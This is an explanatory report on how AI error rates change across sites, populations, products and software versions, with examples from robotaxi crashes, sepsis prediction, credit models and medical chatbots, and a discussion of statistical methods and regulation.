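Reports are most useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible, even if its frequency is unknown. Tesla's crash descriptions, for example, show that remote operators, who can take over the driving when a robotaxi gets stuck, have crashed the cars themselves. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the third such crash, in which an operator trying to free a car from a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

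By November, Motorhead had counted five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. In two of the five reports, Tesla hadn't marked the remote operator in the relevant field, so only the written descriptions showed that one was driving. A test of the driving software alone would have missed these crashes because a person was driving.

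Electrek adds that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Crash reports leave out the interventions that went well, so they can't show how often remote driving fails. That would also require the total number of interventions, which Tesla doesn't disclose. Five crashes would be 1% of 500 interventions but only 0.01% of 50,000.

Reports can lead to action before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports, three of them social media posts, and no crashes or injuries. Four reports are far too few to calculate a rate, but investigators now know what to measure. They could ask Tesla for records of every trip through an active school zone and count those in which the car exceeded the speed limit.

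Crash reports can also be compared with one another without mileage data. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on how the crashes were filtered. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also underrepresented. The comparison can help engineers and regulators decide which situations to examine, but a small share doesn't prove a low rate. If a fleet had the human rate of single-vehicle crashes and three times the human rate of every other kind, single-vehicle crashes would still make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers'.

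## Whether an error rate holds in other places and for other users

A hospital or bank that buys an AI system usually relies on an error rate that someone measured elsewhere. Its own rate may differ because it handles a different mix of cases, or because the system does worse on the same kind of case. Suppose a system errs in 2% of simple cases and 12% of complex ones. If a fifth of a hospital's cases are complex, the overall error rate is 4%. At a second hospital, where half are complex, it is 7%, even though the error rate for each kind of case is the same at both hospitals. If the system errs in 5% of the second hospital's simple cases instead of 2%, perhaps because staff there record symptoms differently, the overall rate rises to 8.5%.

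### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

An overall error rate is an average of the rates for each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall rate = sum of (each group's share of cases × its error rate)

Anyone who knows the rate in each group can therefore estimate the overall rate for another mix of groups. In the audit of three AI scribes, Fox and colleagues found errors in 31.3% of notes, but the rate varied widely with the source of the consultation. The table applies their rate for each source to two invented mixes.

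| Source of the consultation | Notes with an error | Audit's mix | Mostly British | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British recordings | 99 of 228 (43.4%) | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| Simulated American visits | 51 of 180 (28.3%) | 32% | 20% | 25% |
| Scenarios written with traps for scribes | 22 of 120 (18.3%) | 21% | 0% | 25% |
| Scenarios by a writer unaware of the traps | 5 of 37 (13.5%) | 7% | 0% | 25% |
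| **Overall rate** | | **31.3%** | **40.4%** | **25.9%** |

For the mostly British mix, the weighted average is 0.8 × 43.4% + 0.2 × 28.3% = 40.4%. Surprisingly, the scenarios with traps produced fewer faulty notes than the ordinary recordings. Excluding everything the researchers wrote would raise the audit's rate to 36.8%.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of products. Scribe A wrote half of the notes and made errors in 21.3% of them, compared with 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Giving the three products equal weight would raise the overall rate to 34.7%. A clinic that uses one scribe needs the rate for that scribe. But Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the three, partly because Scribe A received transcripts while the others received audio.

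Reweighting can't estimate error rates for cases that nobody tested, which here include hospital wards and languages other than English. It also can't make an estimate from a small sample more precise. The Wilson interval for 5 faulty notes out of 37 runs from about 6% to 28%, and a clinic whose consultations mostly resembled that group would have an equally imprecise estimate.

The method also assumes that each group's rate stays the same in the new place. Waymo makes a similar assumption when it adjusts human crash rates for where its cars drive in each city. The assumption is doubtful for scribes because real consultations are longer and messier than the audit's, which could raise the rate in every row of the table. Access to patient records might lower the rate in every row. Only a test in the new place can show which effect is larger.

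### A sepsis warning model at other hospitals

External validation means testing a system on data from a place or population it was not built on. One of the best-known examples involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5.

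Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan got a much worse result in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They studied 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, and 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

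Moving to a new hospital may explain only part of the drop, because the researchers also changed the reference standard. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Michigan's definition is more useful to a hospital, since an alert does little good once treatment has begun.

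In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and hadn't tuned the model to the hospital. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The threshold doesn't explain the poor result. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it couldn't have caught more sepsis cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The lack of tuning is a better objection, because adapting a model to local records can change how it ranks patients. The 183 patients could also represent a real benefit, although there was only one such patient for every 38 alerts.

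Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined the external tests of the first model and found an average AUC of 0.65, though results varied between sites far more than chance would explain. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered its older models, and agreed that hospitals benefit from testing models locally.

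### The revised sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adapt using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each adapted it. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

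| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the results largely matched the developer's claim. The new version also did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC in the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

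The table shows both reasons for a changed error rate. Sepsis was less common at MetroHealth than at Oregon, so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were right even though its AUC was higher. If only 1.8% of Oregon's visits had involved sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would have been about 8% instead of 26%. But the mix of cases can't explain everything, because specificity also differed between the hospitals. Wong and colleagues think sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside the hospital, as it more often did at Emory and MetroHealth.

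A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's alert settings. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's alert score of 35 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model can't score a patient reliably in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If none of them received a useful warning, the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

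The live alerts could also have made the model look better than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

### How easy patients raise the overall score

Testing a model without showing anyone its alerts avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the revised model on Mass General Brigham's own records, then tested it this way at the system's nine hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits.

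The overall figure combines groups of patients for whom the model performed very differently. The AUC was 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department, who accounted for about 68% of visits and had sepsis in only 0.3% of them. It was only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital, 10% of whom had sepsis. The model was much better at telling very sick patients from people with minor complaints than at distinguishing among patients who were all fairly sick. A hospital that wants to use it only for admitted patients can expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

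The type of hospital mattered much less. The AUC was 0.88 at academic hospitals, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at small rural ones. The definition of sepsis had a larger effect, with an AUC of 0.85 under the CDC's definition and 0.94 under the one used for Medicare's quality reporting.

### Lending when the economy changes

A lender's customers can change even if it never opens a new branch. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) explains that credit analysts distinguish between covariate shift, a change in who applies, and concept drift, a change in how likely the same kind of applicant is to default.

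Changes in who a model is used on can hide changes in the risk of any given person, and vice versa. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) applied a credit model from 2006 to borrowers in 2010, after the financial crisis. Among people with low credit scores, the default rate had fallen because lenders had become stricter about whom they accepted, even though the weak economy had made any given borrower riskier. The old model predicted that 2.4% of this group would default, but 2.77% did. A lender that watched only its default rate would have seen an improvement and might not have noticed that its model was underestimating risk.

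Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained models on about 135,000 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,000 from 2016 (*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, 2026). Between those years, the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before (AUC fell by less than 0.02), but the default probabilities they predicted no longer matched the outcomes.

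This kind of failure can be expensive. In a simplified example, suppose a model's predicted default risk still averages 15.6% when the true rate is 23.3%. Correcting the average multiplies each borrower's odds of default by about 1.6, so a borrower with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of about 15%. The lender in the earlier example breaks even at 14%, so it would lose money on a loan that looked profitable.

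Shoeibi and colleagues removed most of the mismatch by shifting all the predictions to match the 2016 default rate. A lender couldn't have done that when it approved the loans, because it didn't yet know how many borrowers would default. The data also don't show whether the economy, LendingClub's policies or something else caused the rise.

Economic data can help before defaults occur, but the measured gain is small. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) trained models on US mortgages from the boom years and tested them on mortgages from the crisis, which defaulted about seven times as often. Adding two public economic indicators as ordinary inputs made the models rank the crisis loans less accurately. Using the same indicators to adjust how a model weighed each loan's history raised the AUC, but only by 0.006 to 0.013 when Tan repeated the test on a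 second set of mortgages.

A sudden change can affect many banks' models at once. In the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), more than a third of the UK banks surveyed in August 2020 said the pandemic had made their models perform worse. This is the banks' own assessment, so it doesn't show how much their error rates rose.

### The product around the model

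An LLM's error rate also depends on the product that contains it. Researchers usually test a model through a programming interface, which lets their software send it thousands of questions. But doctors and patients use an app, which may add hidden instructions, search for references or send the question to a different model.

Wu and colleagues checked whether this matters for the medical advice in NOHARM. They typed the 100 original cases into several clinical AI products by hand and compared the scores with automated tests of the same systems. Every product with both results scored lower in the manual test. The check was exploratory. The researchers did the manual tests in April and May 2026 and the automated ones in May and June, so updates to the systems could explain some of the difference. One company said its product was in the middle of an update and asked for a second test.

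The check doesn't establish how much worse the products are, or why, though hidden instructions could plausibly account for part of the gap. The researchers think instructions built into the clinical tools also explain why asking for complete answers lowered those tools' scores. The check is still a good reason for a hospital to test the product its staff will use, with the same settings.

### Significant results that depend on the judge

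A statistically significant difference in error rates can disappear or reverse when a different model grades the answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, tested this with simulated questions about mental health. They varied the patient's gender, race, medical history and writing style, and collected 29,256 answers from three LLMs. Other LLMs judged whether each answer contained false or missing information, and whether it advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or seek tests or a specialist.

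The judges often disagreed about the same answers. One judge's ratings showed that a model recommended seeing a clinician more often when the patient's message lacked detail, while another's showed that it did so less often. Both results were statistically significant, so a researcher with only one judge could have published either conclusion.

A statistically significant result can still depend on which judge graded the answers, because significance tests account for chance in which questions were sampled, not for the judge's habits. Collecting more answers would make each judge's result look more certain but wouldn't bring the two judges' results closer together.

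When grading the type of advice, the judges agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.118. In one comparison, two judges agreed on 97.6% of answers but had a kappa of zero, because both said almost no answers recommended tests or specialists.

The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and had no answer key. Wu and colleagues used a much stronger model with a detailed list of actions for each case. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78). Liu's experiment is therefore weak evidence against LLM grading in general, but it supports the paper's advice to use several judges and publish how closely those judges agree.

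### What a local check needs

Stanford Medicine built local checks into ChatEHR, a system that lets staff ask an LLM about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that each fixed task, such as deciding whether a patient is eligible for transfer, has its own test set of local records with answers from clinicians. Staff can also ask their own questions, which no test set could fully cover, so the hospital analyzed a 10% sample of sessions.

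Summaries were the most common request. On average, a summary contained an estimated 0.73 claims that the record didn't support and 1.60 that it contradicted. These averages don't show how many summaries were free of errors.

A smaller organization can do a simpler version. It needs a sample of its own cases, drawn at random from all its sites, shifts and types of user. If it picks only the cases that staff remember or complain about, the sample will have the same problem as the incident reports described earlier.

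It also needs a review standard that reviewers write down before they see the results and don't change afterward. To compare its rate with a published one, it has to use the published standard. Privacy measures can interfere with the review. Fox and colleagues point out that anyone who removes patients' names from transcripts and notes should replace each name with the same substitute in both, because reviewers can't spot a name the AI invented if the names are blank.

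Finally, it should decide how large a margin of error it can accept, because that determines the size of the sample:

cases needed = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

If a clinic expects errors in 30% of notes and wants to measure the rate to within 5 percentage points, it needs to check about 320 notes, each from a different consultation. For a margin of 10 points, about 80 are enough.

A random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter most. If 10% of the clinic's consultations are by telephone, a random sample of 320 notes will include about 32 telephone notes, and the margin for their error rate will be about 16 points. The clinic could instead review 160 telephone notes and 160 others, then weight the two rates by 10% and 90%. The margin for telephone notes would fall to about 7 points, while the margin for the overall rate would rise only from 5 points to 6.4.

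A hospital needs data from far more visits to test a model for a rare condition. To measure a sepsis model's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 370 patients with sepsis if it expects the model to catch 60% of them. Finding that many patients would take about 5,800 visits at Oregon's rate of sepsis and more than 20,000 at MetroHealth's.

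## Whether an error rate survives a new software version

AI companies often replace a model before researchers have published its error rate. Bean and colleagues tested chatbots with members of the public in 2024 and published the results in 2026. Saturn left one of its 18 models out of its average because the model's maker had already retired it. A buyer therefore needs to know whether an error rate measured on one version applies to the next.

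### Products that change without notice

Buyers often can't tell which version a published rate describes. Fox and colleagues collected most of the notes in their audit of three AI scribes between August 9 and 11, 2026, but 121 of the 565 came from a pilot in June. None of the products gave a version number. The audit's 31.3% rate may therefore combine results from two versions of each scribe, and a clinic that buys one now can't check whether it is getting either version. The researchers didn't regenerate the June notes in August, so they had no pairs of notes to compare for changes in a product.

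Chatbots can also change while keeping the same name. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports a retest of GPT-4 on practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam and notes that the model's update schedule was opaque. GPT-4 could browse the web during the retest, and the practice papers are online, so it may have looked up some of the answers.

Readers may also attach old figures to new models. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reported on the July revision of the NOHARM medical advice test, which covered newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the article's figure for omissions, 76.6% of harmful errors, came from the December 2025 version, which tested older models. The revised figure was similar, so this mix-up matters little, though other results changed much more between the versions.

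A company that has just updated its product may want a retest, and a score for the current version is more useful to buyers. But Lazarus quotes the chief executive of OpenEvidence, a medical search company, who objected to retests for AI systems that can remember the questions. Testers should offer a retest to every company or to none, because a company that can keep the better of two scores gains an advantage by chance alone.

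### What successive models got wrong

Newer models don't always make fewer errors. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 ChatGPT models the same 45 cases, ten times each. The cases came from people who had asked an online community whether to seek care. Each model had to choose between emergency care, a non-emergency doctor's visit and self-care.

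Accuracy did not improve overall from older models to newer ones. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. A chatbot that told everyone to make a non-emergency visit would have scored 67%, because that was the right answer in 30 of the 45 cases.

The table compares three of the models, with counts calculated from the error figures that Kopka and colleagues report.

| Model, oldest first | Correct, of 450 answers | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
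|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 203 | 247 | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | 310 | 96 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 233 | 216 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 was much less accurate than the older o4-mini-high but more cautious. It gave 120 more answers that were too urgent and 43 fewer that were not urgent enough. It is therefore the better model if telling a patient to stay home when they need a doctor is more than about 2.8 times as bad as sending someone for care they don't need.

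GPT-5 did worse than its predecessors on one of the test's two emergency cases. It underrated that emergency in two of ten attempts without reasoning and in three of ten with it. Every other model, including the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, recognized both emergencies every time. One case is far too little to estimate a rate, but it shows that an update can introduce a dangerous error and a later one can remove it.

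NOHARM also gives little support to the idea that severe errors fall steadily with newer models. In the December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues found that a model's release date barely predicted how safe its advice was. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's latest model, had only average safety among models from companies other than OpenAI and gave the least complete advice in that group. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fewest severe errors of any single model, according to PPC Land.

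That result is weak evidence about progress over several years, because all but one of the LLMs had come out within the previous year. The July 2026 revision tested 45 LLMs, including earlier generations. The rate of potential severe harm still varied widely among its main systems, so a hospital can't infer a model's rate from its release date.

Exam scores have risen more consistently. In *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*, GPT-3.5 answered 60 of 149 Japanese board exam questions correctly, GPT-4 answered 101 and GPT-5 answered 114.

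Some gains on public tests may come from familiarity with the questions. The AI company Mercor reports that GPT-5.5 scored 76.7% on a public medical test and GPT-5.4 scored 74.2%. On 200 similar questions that Mercor kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 60.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 62.1%. The private result casts doubt on the public gain, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was worse, because the gap is equivalent to fewer than three questions.

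Rankings can become outdated too. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* compares 20 models on 900 medical cases. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick held the top two places in an earlier edition but now rank 9th and 19th. Better competitors may explain some of the drop, but Cortico also changed how it marks the answers. Some of the AI models that wrote the reference answers are also in the ranking, which makes small differences in score harder to trust.

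There is less evidence on successive models in finance. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, which suggests that their main finding wasn't specific to one version. The results don't show whether the newer model makes fewer mistakes on exact rules, such as those for pension tax.

### A test that contained only prime numbers

In the well-known 2023 paper *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March 2023 version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version only 2.4%, which seemed to show that GPT-4 had become much worse.

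The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite," so the apparent loss of ability was a change in the model's usual answer.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers to the test. With these included, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in the June version, still a large drop but much smaller than the one they first reported. They attributed part of it to that version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

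A fair test needs cases for each possible correct answer, and its results should show the error rate for each kind of case. On a triage test with only emergencies, for example, an update that made a chatbot less cautious would lower its score even if its advice to most patients had improved.

The study also found that the share of GPT-4's computer code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop occurred because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A programmer could delete the marks, but a bank's software that ran the code automatically would have failed. Evaluators should therefore record formatting failures separately from wrong answers and report both.

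### Comparing two versions on the same cases

The most efficient way to compare two versions is to give them identical cases. Suppose an old and a new version of a triage chatbot each answer the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The number of errors fell from 100 to 80. Both versions were right in 870 cases and both were wrong in 50, so those 920 cases can't show which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 80. If the versions were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 40 would favor each version. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

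(30 − 50)² / (30 + 50) = 5

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the improvement is statistically significant. An analyst who treated the two totals as coming from different sets of cases would not have found it significant, because a gap that large would then occur by chance about 12% of the time.

Suppose a new version fixes 50 of the old version's errors but makes 30 new ones. Total errors fall by 20, but if 12 of the new errors are severe and only 5 of the fixed ones were, severe errors rise by seven. A split of 12 to 5 could easily be chance, since 17 coin tosses would come out at least that uneven about 14% of the time. The developer should therefore test more high-risk cases before releasing the update.

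Errors introduced by an update may be harder for users to catch. A doctor who has learned that a chatbot tends to miss drug interactions will check for them, but won't know to look for a mistake it started making last week.

A new version can score higher overall and still make errors that the old version didn't. On the dental radiology exam, GPT-5 got 13 more questions right than GPT-4, with a p-value of 0.049 on McNemar's test. That result implies that exactly one of the two models was right on roughly 37 to 43 questions, depending on which form of the test the researchers used. GPT-5 therefore got about 12 to 15 questions wrong that GPT-4 had answered correctly.

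Small samples seldom show whether an error rate has changed between versions. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, researchers asked ChatGPT-4 the same 51 two-option questions three times. It got 47 right at first, 46 after 15 days and 50 after 180 days. After 15 days, two right answers had become wrong and one wrong answer had become right. Even if every change is in the same direction, at least six answers must change for the difference to be statistically significant, so three can't show a real change. The gain by day 180 isn't significant either. On the study's multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT-4 scored highest at 15 days and was below its starting score at 180 days.

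Some answers change even without an update. In a study by Kopka and colleagues, o4-mini-high attempted each of 45 cases ten times and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 20 of them. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, three chatbots changed 16 of their 36 answers between April 2024 and March 2025, some for the better and some for the worse. Some of those changes could be due to chance. Asking each version every question several times helps to separate chance from the effect of an update.

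Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, removed this variation by making each model always choose its most likely next word. They studied small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming tasks, the older models each solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and each newer model failed 17 to 40 of the tasks its predecessor had solved.

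Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would go wrong after an update. No single warning sign worked best for every task and every update, and the new errors weren't simply the cases that were hardest for the old model. A hospital therefore can't rely on rechecking only the cases where the old version had low confidence. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but that works only while the old model is available.

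Going back to the old version can cause more errors than it avoids. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well LLMs judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, but moving back would lose 21.8% of the newer one's. These figures imply that Llama 3.1 made about 19% more correct judgments than Llama 3. A different prompt led to far more losses in nearly every model family, so a company should also repeat the comparison when it changes the prompt.

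### Driving totals that combine many releases

Waymo's crash rate combines every software release since its driverless service began. Waymo explains that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data to compare releases reliably. The first point is correct, since the IIHS counted 50 million driverless miles through 2024 and Waymo counts 271.3 million through June 2026, which means more than four-fifths of the miles came after 2024.

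An error rate that combines several software versions can hide a bad release. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, and its cars drove 16 million miles on the new version over four weeks. They would have about 21 injury crashes instead of 11, but the overall rate since the service began would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71.

Analyzing that release separately would probably reveal the problem, because 21 crashes is far more than chance would usually produce when 11 are expected. A smaller increase would be much harder to detect. Confirming a 20% rise in injury crashes would take about 277 million miles by the formula Kalra and Paddock used, or roughly 16 months of driving at 4 million miles a week. Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then. Serious injuries are so rare that even a doubling could not be detected after four weeks.

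The rate can also change because the cars drive in different places. Phoenix's share of Waymo's total driverless miles fell from 56% through 2024 to 34% through June 2026, while Los Angeles's share grew from 10% to 25%. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its overall rate would be 0.63 instead of 0.67 if each city's rate were the same but the miles were divided among cities as they were through 2024. Waymo adjusts its human baseline for location, but anyone comparing Waymo's crash rate from one year to the next would have to make a similar adjustment.

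Before a release, a developer can run the old and new software through the same recorded or simulated situations and count the cases where their results differ, as in McNemar's test. This comparison can show, for example, whether the new software stops for a school bus that the old software passed. Waymo says it evaluates the vehicle, its driving behavior and its operations against set criteria for every new version.

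Only miles driven after an update can show how other people react to the change. A car that brakes earlier for pedestrians might hit fewer of them but get rear-ended more often, and a simulation will predict this only if its simulated drivers follow and brake like real ones. Road miles also include situations that nobody thought to simulate. A company could install the update on a randomly chosen half of its cars in each city, so both versions face similar traffic and weather. Comparing how often the two versions have frequent events, such as hard braking, would then give an early warning of problems.

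### How regulators handle updates

A US medical device maker usually needs new permission from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Because developers may want to retrain AI models often, a 2022 law lets the agency approve some changes in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes and how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

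How well a plan protects patients depends partly on what an update must do to pass. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain its cancer-detection software as long as sensitivity doesn't fall. An update would pass even if it missed five cancers that the old version found, as long as it found five others that the old version missed. A stricter plan could also limit the number of new misses, or require a doctor to review each one before release.

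The FDA guidance also covers monitoring after an update, which matters because the test images may not represent the hospitals that use the device. If the company records the version number with each result, it can compare error rates before and after the change, but it still needs a reliable way to find the cancers that the software missed.

Many LLM products may never need such a plan. According to Lazarus, the FDA in January 2026 gave AI tools that support doctors' decisions more freedom, provided that doctors can check the reasoning independently. If a tool falls outside the device rules, its maker can replace the underlying model without asking the FDA. A hospital can protect itself with a contract that requires notice of updates, and by rerunning its own test cases before staff use the new version. Banking has a similar gap, because the Federal Reserve's guidance on monitoring models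 excludes generative AI.

US road safety law relies more on action after release. NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before companies install it, but it can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. The company can often carry out the recall by sending new software to the cars, as Waymo did after its cars passed stopped school buses.

A completed recall doesn't prove that the new software works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the US and updated their software remotely to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it.
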